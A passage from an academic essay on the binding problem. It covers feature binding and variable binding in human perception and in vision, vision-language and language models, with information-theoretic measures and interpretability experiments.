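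This result supports LaRock, because something other than extra synchrony would have to sustain the shape. But the support is weak, since the sample was small and scalp electrodes can miss synchrony within small groups of cells. The experiment also has little bearing on the unity of a whole experience, because a person who sees only scattered dots presumably still sees them together in one visual field.

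LaRock's distinction looks stronger for attention. In *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, Ro, Pierce and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity during a discrimination task that demanded a lot of attention. When people made binding errors, a response that reflects the spatial attention evoked by a stimulus was smaller, but activity before the stimulus and the earliest responses to it were not. This fits the view that attention helps pair features correctly.

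Someone who makes such an error may see a red square and a blue circle but report a red circle, which is one object with one colour and one shape. If the report describes the experience accurately, the person's brain combined the features but sorted them wrongly. A lapse of attention would then have changed which features the person experienced together, but the person would still have experienced features together. This argument is not conclusive, because some of these reports may be guesses by people who registered the features separately, but it shows how disambiguation could fail without a loss of unity.

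LaRock's own proposal is "interactive hierarchical structuralism". On this view, a unified percept emerges when capacities for organising space interact across lower, intermediate and higher levels of the visual system, and it doesn't reduce to any one cognitive capacity or brain area. LaRock suggests testing this with magnetic pulses that disturb the cortex and with masking, in which a second image follows the first and can prevent people from seeing it. These methods could show that unified percepts depend on such interactions. But it is no easier to see why interacting levels should produce a unified experience than why synchronized cells should. LaRock is right that disambiguation isn't unity, but his objection is specific to synchrony and attention only where it concerns function, because the difficulty about experience arises for any mechanism.

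### A segmenter and an averaged vector

Two simple systems show how far segregation and combination can come apart. The first is a segmenter that labels every region of an image correctly but never forms a representation of any whole object. Give each pixel its own number to begin with. At each step, every pixel takes the lowest number found among itself and its neighbours of the same colour. For a row of three red pixels, one white and two blue, the numbers change as follows:

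| Step | Red | Red | Red | White | Blue | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After one step | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| After two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Nothing changes after the second step. In any image made of plain coloured regions, the same procedure gives every pixel in a region the same number and gives each region a different number. Yet each step involves only a pixel and its neighbours. If the image contains a red square, the procedure never represents its shape, size or number of corners.

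Functional combination requires a representation that the system itself can use as a unit. The pixels numbered 1 may together represent the square, in the sense that a person looking at the numbers could recover it from them, but this system has no process that treats those pixels as one thing. Adding a process that collects the pixels with each number and passes them on as a group would provide functional combination. Whether a system has functional combination therefore depends on the whole system, not just on the map of numbers. The conclusion that this system lacks it also doesn't automatically apply to practical segmentation networks, which may form representations of objects in order to produce their labels.

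People sometimes report something similar. Revonsuo cites a patient with prosopagnosia, an impairment in recognising faces, who could see the eyes, nose and mouth clearly but said "they just don't add up". The patient had evidently separated the parts but couldn't form a whole face from them. This is a failure to combine parts into an object, but not obviously a failure of phenomenal unity, because the patient still seems to have seen the parts together.

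The second system has the opposite defect. It describes each object by a vector with entries for red, blue, square and circle, then averages the vectors. A red square and a blue circle average to (½, ½, ½, ½), and so do a red circle and a blue square, so the average is as ambiguous as (1, 1, 1, 1) was. Yet the system represents the whole scene in a single vector, which later processes can use all at once.

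In the terms of Bayne and Chalmers, this system could have access unity without objectual unity. Let P be "something is red" and Q be "something is square". The average makes P and Q available together, so the system can use their conjunction:

∃x Red(x) ∧ ∃x Square(x).

It can't use the stronger claim that one and the same thing is red and square:

∃x (Red(x) ∧ Square(x)).

The second formula implies the first, but not the other way round. Without segregation, the system has combined the features of the whole scene but not those of any object in it.

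A single vector can preserve binding information. Suppose the places in the vector stood instead for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The two scenes would then average to (½, 0, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½, 0), which are easy to tell apart. Researchers therefore have to measure how much binding information a vision model's summary token contains, because they can't infer it from the token being one vector.

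### Why relating things requires keeping them apart

Both tasks contribute to the first layer of representational unity, in which features belong to objects. To represent the square as red, a system has to keep the red from being assigned to the circle and also join it to the square. The segmenter sorts the features but has no object to assign the red to, while the averaging system brings all the features together without assigning them to anything in particular.

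At the next layer, where objects form a scene, a system must combine again while keeping the objects separate. To represent the square as being to the left of the circle, for example, it must represent two things and which of them is on the left. Greff and colleagues give this reason for keeping objects separate, since a network can then relate them and assemble them into structures without the objects losing their integrity.

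A possible exception is a detector that responds only to a red square to the left of a blue circle. It registers an instance of the relation without any separate representation of the square or the circle. But a system with only this detector couldn't work out that the circle is to the right of the square, or recognise the same relation between a cup and a plate. To use a relation in these ways, the system has to keep the related items distinct.

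The same is true of beliefs. Suppose a system stores "it is raining" as 1 and "it is not raining" as −1, and averages them whenever it holds both. The result is 0, which is also how it stores having no opinion. Averaging removes the contradiction only by losing both beliefs. To notice the conflict and work out which belief to give up, the system would have to keep them apart long enough to compare them.

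## Feature binding

Feature binding is the assignment of properties such as colour and shape to the right objects. Lianghuan Huang, Yihao Li and colleagues define it mathematically in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* by comparing two descriptions of a scene. The feature code, F, has an entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code, O, has an entry for each possible combination of features, which is 1 if the scene contains an object with that combination.

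The smallest interesting case has two equally likely scenes:

| Scene | F (red, blue, square, circle) | O (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Red circle and blue square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Since the two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is also 1 bit. H(O|F), the uncertainty that remains after learning the feature code, is still 1 bit because F is the same in both scenes.

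Now let Z be a system's representation of the scene, such as the activations at one stage of a network. The binding information in Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the object code:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z).

If Z is only a list of the features present, it is the same for both scenes and contains no binding information. Adding an error-free detector for red squares supplies the whole bit. If the detector errs one time in ten, whichever scene is present, Z contains only about 0.53 bits, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

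Sometimes the features alone reveal the objects. Suppose that the two possible scenes are a lone red square and a lone blue circle. A list of features then identifies the object, and I(O;Z) is 1 bit even though the system has bound nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore also define the binding information *beyond features*, which is

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

For the lone objects this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the two scenes in the table, the perfect red-square detector gives 1 − 0 = 1. The equation holds because the object code determines the feature code. Anyone who knows which objects are present also knows which features are present.

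The definition doesn't depend on how a network represents combinations of features. A network with one unit for every combination would score the same as one that codes colours and shapes separately and links them, if both distinguished the same scenes equally well. Researchers have to choose the features and objects in advance. Two red squares count as a single entry in O unless position is one of the features.

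Huang and colleagues prove that binding information can't increase from one stage of a network to the next. The image must therefore contain at least as much of it as any representation the network computes from the image, and a photograph of the two shapes gets a perfect score. But a photograph doesn't assign red to the square in any sense that matters here. The definition doesn't measure whether a network has put the information into a form that later stages can use. Actual measurements partly reflect this, because they detect only what a particular classifier can extract.

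### Illusory conjunctions

People can register the features of objects but lose track of which features belong together. In *Illusory conjunctions in the perception of objects* (1982), Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed participants a row of coloured letters with a digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, which drew their attention away from the letters, and then the letters and their colours. They often paired a letter with the colour of another letter, an error called an illusory conjunction.

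To rule out guessing, Treisman and Schmidt compared these errors with reports of features that were not in the display. Suppose there are five possible colours, and three letters each have a different one. Someone who sees a letter's shape but guesses its colour at random will name one of the two other colours in the display two times in five, and one of the two absent colours just as often. But people recombined features from the display more often than they reported absent ones. They seem to have known which colours were present without knowing which letter each belonged to. Similar errors occurred when people only had to judge whether items matched, so the errors weren't just in naming or remembering.

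Having to answer very quickly, like overloaded attention, makes people prone to illusory conjunctions, as Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. In both situations people can't attend to the objects one at a time, which fits Treisman's theory that attention joins features.

Ana Chica presented newer evidence at the 2026 symposium of the Vision Sciences Society. She and her colleagues recorded brain activity while people viewed displays designed to produce binding errors. Regions at the back of the brain were more strongly coupled with parietal and frontal regions when people combined the features correctly, and the earliest visual areas responded more strongly when they combined them incorrectly. This comparison is more informative than one between seeing features and not seeing them, because people register the features whether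 or not they combine them correctly. But the coupling may not produce the binding. People might have been better prepared on some trials, which could both strengthen the coupling and reduce errors, and Chica's group associates some of its electrical recordings with preparation before the stimulus.

### Whether the brain has this problem

Some researchers doubt that the brain has to solve this problem. Vincent Di Lollo called it "ill-posed" in the title of a 2012 paper, and Jeremy Wolfe replied in the same journal that it "lives on". Evidence that the same brain regions code both colour and form has strengthened the doubts, but JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu found that these regions mostly don't code particular combinations of the two.

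Taylor and Xu also studied convolutional networks, an older kind of vision network, trained to recognise objects. Colour and form became increasingly conjunctive at later stages of these networks, meaning that the code for a colour depended more on the form it came with. The comparison with the brain is loose, since the networks saw naturalistic coloured images while the brain result comes from artificial ones. Brain imaging also pools the activity of many cells, so it could miss cells that respond to particular combinations of colour and form.

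If the brain had such cells for every combination, it would have little left to bind. Research on learning suggests something more flexible. People searching for an object defined by a combination of features, such as a red T among red Ls and black Ts, normally take longer when there are more objects. Peter Tse reported at the symposium that this extra time shrinks with practice, until the target almost "pops out" as a lone red letter would. The improvement also transfers to combinations people haven't practised, which would be surprising if practice had merely created a detector for the trained combination.

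Separating features may even help with binding. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han trained artificial networks to recognise objects and their locations. Networks with one pathway for identity and another for location were more accurate than networks with a single pathway, and their advantage grew with the number of objects. If brains resemble these networks, separate processing is useful, even though it creates the need for binding.

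In a talk called "Two ways to see a red square", the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that vision represents the same combination of features in several formats for different purposes. Much research assumes that vision binds features by attributing them to the same object, so that seeing a red square means representing one thing as both red and square. He argued that this fails to explain binding that occurs outside attentive, object-centred processing. In his view, object-based binding is especially useful for passing information to systems outside vision, such as those for verbal report. Other kinds serve processes within vision, such as ensemble coding, which summarises a group of items without describing each one.

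If Quilty-Dunn is right, experiments that ask people what they saw mainly test object-based binding. Someone could report an illusory conjunction even though another representation in their visual system contained the correct pairing. His view also matters for unity, because a visual system might register that redness and squareness go together in a crowded patch without representing any particular thing as red and square. The features would be bound, but the representation would lack what Bayne and Chalmers call objectual unity, which requires the features to belong to one object. Huang and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this kind of binding from object-based binding, because it doesn't test how the system codes the combination.

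### Colours and shapes in a vision transformer

Huang and colleagues applied their measure to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They combined eight colours and eight shapes into 64 possible objects. For each image they chose six colours and six shapes at random, then picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appeared at least once. They placed these objects at random positions without overlap.

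This design leaves far more uncertainty about the objects than about the features. The test images had 131 possible choices of colours and shapes, so H(F) is log₂131, or about 7.0 bits. For each choice there are 8,058,525,440 ways to pick the 18 objects, which adds about 32.9 bits and brings H(O) to 39.9 bits. Someone who knew every colour and shape in an image would still lack more than four-fifths of the information about its objects.

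To estimate how much of this the network retains, Huang and colleagues trained a probe for each possible object. Each probe receives the network's representation and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, then outputs a probability that its own object is present. Its penalty is −log₂*p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a probability of ½ gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of ¼ gives two. The average total penalty for an image estimates H(O|Z), the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from 39.9 gives the binding information.

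They tested the summary token with three types of probe, then tested the full set of image-patch tokens, which they call spatial tokens.

| Representation and probe | Binding information | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
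| All spatial tokens, attention probe | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. It can use redness and squareness as separate evidence for a red square, but it can't detect whether they belong to the same object, and it recovered almost no information beyond the features themselves. A quadratic probe can also multiply pairs of entries, so it can respond to a colour and a shape jointly.

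Huang and colleagues then restricted the quadratic probes so that the probes for all red objects shared the same weights for red, the probes for all squares shared the same weights for square, and so on. This lost only 2.4 bits. The result bears on the objection by Greff and colleagues that object-specific representations have no common format. In this network, much of the information about red squares and red circles is in a common format that shows both are red.

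A probe can only show that a representation contains at least a certain amount of information, since a better probe might find more. The conclusion that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information therefore depends on Huang and colleagues' assumption that the deep network extracts nearly all the binding information the token contains. This is plausible, because the deep network has dozens of times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but extracted only 1.5 bits more. The deep network was right about roughly 90 per cent of individual objects, compared with 72 per cent for a probe that always answers "absent", but as with the imperfect red-square detector, fairly high accuracy can go with a large loss of information.

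The attention probe instead computes a query for each possible object, compares it with every spatial token, and takes a weighted average of the tokens that match best. A quadratic step then classifies the object as present or absent. When the object is present, the largest weight almost always falls on a patch that shows it, so the information is mostly local. The vector for a patch of the red square can specify both the colour and the shape, and the probe only has to find that patch.

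This also explains how the summary token can lose so much that the spatial tokens keep. The spatial tokens have a separate vector for each place, whereas the summary token has to represent 18 objects in a single vector. Huang and colleagues found that binding is harder when objects hide one another. In rendered scenes of three-dimensional shapes, lowering the camera from high above the objects to near the ground reduced the share of binding information beyond features from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent. This test combined the summary token with an average of the spatial tokens, so the figures aren't comparable with the 94.1 per cent in the table.

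### Information that a network uses

As with any probe, the figure of 92.2 per cent doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. The attention probe learned from labelled examples to select the right patch, and the network may have no later stage that makes a similar selection.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) did this with Qwen2-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They showed it four coloured shapes in a two-by-two grid and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one of them. In the layers that retrieve the answer, they altered the keys of the image patches so that two objects exchanged the signals marking their positions. The pixels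 stayed the same, but the model tended to name the colour of the other object. The intervention succeeded 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of positions.

The model therefore seems to bind features by place. It first locates the relevant object and then retrieves the features found there. Assouel and colleagues call the position signals "symbol-like" because they work the same way whatever the object looks like. Treisman gave attention a similar role, although no one directs the model to a place and it can look up several places at once.

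The same mechanism explains some of the model's errors. In another task, the model saw a grid of objects with a caption describing all but one of them, and had to describe the last. With sixteen objects, it was right 79 per cent of the time when the objects were varied, but only 59 per cent when they shared four colours and four shapes. The position signals were also weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one layer with an average state from varied images that had the target in the same position. This raised accuracy to 70 per cent, closing about half of the gap, so weak position signals cause a good part of the errors but probably not all. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the signals, and they studied only one model.

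### Errors in vision-language models

Campbell and colleagues had already found human-like binding errors in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, models had to detect whether an image contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose towards fifty. When the target was the only green object, the models made no errors regardless of the number of objects, so that number alone can't explain the failures.

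In another task, the models had to describe every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The first two objects share a colour and the last two share a shape, so a model that mixes up features may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

To Campbell and colleagues, these errors suggest that the models represent colours and shapes as reusable parts, which also lets them handle new combinations. If a model had a separate code for every combination, the codes for a green X and a green triangle wouldn't overlap, and there would be nothing to mix up. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-VL by comparing its representations of single coloured letters. Letters that shared one feature had moderately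 similar representations, as one would expect if the model reuses features. The model also paid more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that didn't.

The models that Campbell and colleagues tested are now old. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave several models a similar task, finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini scored 50 and 54 per cent, at or near chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98 per cent. The mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 98 per cent when it could reason before answering, and 90 per cent when it couldn't. Each condition had only 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 50 and 98 per cent is large.

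Lightweight models still struggled with larger displays in the second half of 2025. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave 1,250 people and three such models from Google the same images of up to 256 objects. On the largest and most varied displays, where no single feature identified the target, the models were wrong 40 to 50 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. But not every error in such a task is a binding error. The models also missed about half of the targets in the largest displays when they had to find a plain yellow square among textured yellow ones. The lack of texture alone identifies that target, so the models must have had trouble detecting the feature itself.

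The opposite mistake is to treat every correct answer as evidence of binding. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked three small models about the colours of objects in photographs, with three options per question. One of them, Idefics2, answered 77 per cent correctly. When a plain grey image replaced the photograph, it still answered 54 per cent correctly, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. It could apparently guess many of the colours from the question and the options.

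Haputhanthri and colleagues also found a model using a shortcut in visual search. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly whether a target was present, and another to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both were almost perfect when the image contained at most one target. With several targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects still did well. The other had evidently learned some regularity of the training images rather than how to find an object with a given colour and shape.

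These results suggest that models can overcome binding errors much as people do, by dealing with objects one at a time. Wick's results only partly fit this. GPT-5.5 produced more reasoning text as the number of letters grew, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced almost none and was just as accurate. Either it didn't need to go through the letters one by one, or it did so without writing out the steps.

Wick's task also tests only one combination, which corresponds to a single entry in the object code. A model could pass by detecting red Ts reliably while confusing the colours of everything else. Describing the whole scene, as in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, is a stricter test. Frontier models of 2026 do not generally fail at feature binding, but 98 per cent on this task doesn't show that they have solved it for crowded scenes. Not all of their remaining visual weaknesses are binding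 failures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent of the tasks and people solved 96.1 per cent, but many of these tasks require scanning an image repeatedly and keeping count.

### What successful feature binding shows

A network that binds features correctly has some representational integration, at the layer where features belong to objects. Huang and colleagues' percentages provide a measure of this integration, relative to a chosen set of features and objects. If the network also uses the pairings, as Qwen2-VL does when it names a colour, it has something like the access version of objectual unity, because it can report that the square is red.

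None of this requires the network to relate one object to another, as we saw with the lists {red, square} and {blue, circle}. Huang and colleagues' measure doesn't capture such relations either. If the only two possible scenes are a red square to the left of a blue circle and a red square to the right of one, and position is not among the features, the object code is (1, 0, 0, 1) in both scenes. H(O) is zero, so there is no binding information to gain, whether or not the network can tell the scenes apart.

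Including position among the features would remove this particular ambiguity. The network could then represent a red square at the left and a blue circle at the right, which together imply that the square is to the left of the circle. But the network would still have to compare the two positions to derive that relation. Qwen2-VL uses an object's position to look up its colour, and it could do this for every object without comparing any two positions.

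Chodavarapu's results suggest that a model can be better at one of these abilities than the other. LLaVA-NeXT, another of the small models, answered 79 per cent of the questions about colour correctly with the photograph and 40 per cent with the grey image. It scored 43 per cent with the photograph and 34 per cent with the grey image on questions about where one object was relative to another. The photograph therefore helped much more with the colours of objects than with their arrangement. The two sets of questions mostly used photographs from different collections, which may account for some of the difference.

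## Variable binding

"Ann gave Bob the book" and "Bob gave Ann the book" mention the same people and the same object but describe different events. To distinguish them, a system has to represent that Ann is the giver in the first and the recipient in the second. Variable binding is this assignment of the right item to each role. The roles of giver, recipient and gift are the variables, and the items are their fillers.

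Detectors for Ann, Bob, giver and recipient would output (1, 1, 1, 1) for both sentences, just as the detectors for colours and shapes did for two different scenes. But a role is more abstract than a shape. A network can recognise a square by its corners, whereas nothing about Ann marks her as a giver. Almost anything can fill a role. *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* notes that anyone who understands "Alice ordered a tea from Bob" should understand the same sentence with any other customer, drink and seller. One item can also fill several roles at once. Ann is both giver and recipient if she gives herself a book, whereas a square can't also be a circle.

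Variable binding also lets a system apply a rule to whatever fills a role. Van der Velde and de Kamps discuss the rule that if someone gives an object to a recipient, the recipient owns it:

gives(*x*, *y*, *z*) ⇒ owns(*y*, *z*).

The rule doesn't refer to anyone by name, so to apply it to Ann's gift, a system has to identify the recipient, Bob, and assign him the role of owner. Feature binding isn't enough for this, because a system can record that the square is red without being able to move an item from one role to another.

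The brain cannot have a separate detector for every sentence. Van der Velde and de Kamps cite George Miller's estimate that a human vocabulary allows about 10²⁰ sentences of up to 20 words, roughly a hundred times their figure for the age of the universe in seconds. People can tell who did what to whom in nearly any of these sentences, even when one contains a name they have never heard.

### Smolensky's tensor products

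*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how a network could represent roles and fillers as patterns of activity. Many such techniques now exist, and *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) calls this one probably the simplest. Smolensky's method gives every filler and role a vector, multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, and adds the results.

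Let Ann be (3, 4) and Bob (5, 0), and let the giver role be (1, 0) and the recipient role (0, 1). The book is the gift in both sentences, so we leave it out. Adding the vectors for Ann and Bob gives (8, 4) no matter who gave the book to whom. Smolensky's method instead takes the outer product of each filler with its role, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a grid. The table shows each grid as its top row followed by its bottom row.

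| Sentence | Ann with her role | Bob with his role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gave Bob the book | (3, 0), (4, 0) | (0, 5), (0, 0) | (3, 5), (4, 0) |
| Bob gave Ann the book | (0, 3), (0, 4) | (5, 0), (0, 0) | (5, 3), (0, 4) |

The sums differ, so the grid preserves the distinction that (8, 4) loses. Multiplying each row by the giver vector, entry by entry, and adding the products identifies the giver. For the first sentence this gives (3×1 + 5×0, 4×1 + 0×0) = (3, 4), which is Ann. Multiplying by the recipient vector gives (5, 0), which is Bob.

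With these role vectors, each role has its own column. The method works equally well if the roles are spread over both columns, for instance as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). It requires only that the role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

Now suppose the giver is still (1, 0) but the recipient is (0.6, 0.8). These vectors aren't orthogonal, because multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives 0.6 rather than 0. The grid for "Ann gave Bob the book" becomes (6, 4), (4, 0), and multiplying it by the giver vector gives (6, 4), which is Ann plus 0.6 times Bob. A system that picked the nearest known person would still answer correctly, since (6, 4) is 3 units from Ann and about 4.1 from Bob. But the more alike the role vectors are, the more of Bob is mixed into the answer. If they are identical,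 the answer is (8, 4) again, and "Bob gave Ann the book" has the same grid as "Ann gave Bob the book".

*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) remedies this by multiplying by a separate "unbinding" vector for each role. In this example, the unbinding vector for the giver is (1, −0.75). It gives 1 when multiplied by the giver vector and 0 when multiplied by the recipient vector, so it cancels Bob's contribution and recovers exactly (3, 4). Such vectors exist as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Only two vectors can be independent in two dimensions, so adding the gift as a third role would generally make exact recovery impossible. But according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), recovery can still be highly accurate in practice when the roles aren't independent.

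A further difficulty arises when there are two facts to remember. Suppose Ann gave Bob the book and Bob later gave it back. Adding the two grids from the table gives (8, 8), (4, 4). But this is also the sum for "Ann gave herself the book" and "Bob gave himself the book", because in both cases each person appears once as giver and once as recipient. Each grid binds each person to a role, but the sum doesn't show which roles belong to the same event.

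One solution is to bind every filler to an event as well as a role, but this makes the representation larger. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) notes that each additional role bound to a filler multiplies the number of entries in the representation by the length of the vectors. If the vectors have 100 entries, binding each filler to one role requires a representation with 10,000 entries, and binding it to an event as well requires a million.

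### Binding identifiers in language models

Smolensky's scheme shows that a network *could* bind variables. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for the method that language models had actually learned. They gave models short texts which said, for example, that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, then asked for Bob's city. The model can't have learned this answer in training, so it has to pair Bob with Thailand in its activations while reading. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does so in four steps:

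1. It assigns an abstract tag, or binding identifier, to each pair in the text.
2. It adds the tag for the first pair to its vectors for Alice and for France.
3. It does the same for Bob and Thailand with a different tag.
4. When asked about Bob, it retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

The model represents an attribute *a* in pair *k* as *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*), where *f*(*a*) depends only on the attribute and the tag *b*(*k*) only on the pair. Within a pair, the person's tag may differ from the country's, as long as the model treats the two as a match.

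To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to exchange the tags inside LLaMA-30B, a language model released in 2023. Before any exchange, the model paired people with the right countries at least 99 per cent of the time. Exchanging only the countries' tags cut accuracy to 3 per cent or less. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model was systematically giving Alice Bob's country and Bob Alice's. Exchanging only the people's tags had the same effect. Exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

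The tags also worked outside the task they came from. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then inserted tags from other tasks. The capitals task's own tags gave 88 per cent accuracy, tags from a task about fruits gave 80 per cent, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. But tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47 per cent, and in another task the model used a different method.

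Adding tags is enough because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Alice and her tag are in one vector, and France and its tag are in another. If the model added the vectors for both people and both countries together, the sum would not show which tag came with which item, just as adding Ann to Bob lost the information about who gave the book. The method therefore binds items without gathering them into one vector, unlike a tensor product, which holds all its pairs in one grid.

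Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging the positions of the people or of the countries in the model's activations had little effect on its answers. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui nonetheless reported in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) that models encode the order in which items occur, and that this information causally affects binding. The two results are compatible because a model could use order to assign the tags, which then stay with the items even if an experimenter moves them. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) identify parts of vision models that contribute to creating the tags, but they still describe how transformers in general create them as unknown.

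### Position, names and pointers

By 2025, the prevailing view was that language models retrieve an item by the position of its group in the text. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model would find that pie is in the second clause and then fetch the person from the second clause. Most of the evidence came from texts with very few groups. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this view on lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine retrieval by position with two other methods.

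One of these, the lexical mechanism, uses the item named in the question. Asked what Ann loves, the model finds the clause that contains Ann and takes the food from it. The other, the reflexive mechanism, uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer. A pointer is useful because language models of this kind can only pass information forward through a text. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because the model hasn't read that word yet. So when the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by searching for a person whose vector contains information about tea. It has to use "tea" to get a pointer to Tim, then follow it.

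The three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts to tell them apart. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on both texts and copied its vector for the last token of the second text into the run on the first. They did this at a layer where the model had gathered the information for retrieval but had not yet retrieved the answer.

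| What the copied vector carries | Answer the model should give in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the group, here the second (positional mechanism) | Jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" (lexical mechanism) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" (reflexive mechanism) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, position determined the answer when it indicated the first or last of 20 groups, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the positional mechanism located the right group only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more exact. The model relied mainly on the pointer when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the name in the question when the answer came last, and on both when the answer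 was in the middle.

If the answer is "pie", it's hard to tell a pointer to "pie" from the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the first text. When they copied the vector from the layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied it from the next layer, it answered "cod". This is good evidence that the earlier vector contained a pointer and not the answer.

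They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula and fitted it to the model's behaviour. The formula's probabilities for the possible answers had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone gave 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating all answers as equally likely. These scores measure how well the formula predicts the model's behaviour after an intervention, including its mistakes, not how often the model is right.

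The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All of them are now old, and newer models may combine the mechanisms differently. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

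None of these experiments tests whether a model can distinguish "Ann gave Bob the book" from "Bob gave Ann the book". In the examples about food, the people always love and the foods are always loved, so a model could pair each person with the right food without representing which role each one has. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise draw the items for different roles from separate sets, and they use each item only once in a list. The results show how models keep track of which items belong together, which is only part of variable binding.

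### Following variables through a program

A task is more demanding when the same item can play either role. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to read simple computer programs. Each program has 16 lines that each assign a value to a variable, and a last line that names the variable whose value the model must give. A short version might read b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a query for z. The model has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8.

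Here q receives a value in one assignment and supplies it in another, and "q = b" means something different from "b = q". A chain can have up to four steps, and every program also contains assignments irrelevant to the question, some of which branch off the relevant chain. Wu and colleagues made some of the irrelevant chains long too, so the model can't succeed by picking the number attached to the longest chain.

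The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer should be a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Then accuracy jumped to 56 per cent, because the model had learned to choose a number from the first or second line. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to begin near the top of a program. When the answer was on the first line, the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. In the final phase, accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent on programs that Wu and colleagues had kept out of training, wherever the answer was and however many steps led to it.

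To find out how the model did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, such as the 8 in b = 8, and recorded the resulting activations. They then copied these activations into a run on the original program, one location at a time, to see where this changed the answer. In many programs, the number moved along the chain over successive layers, reaching the b in q = b, then the q in z = q, and finally the end of the program. Specific attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, carried out specific steps, and one head took part in two.

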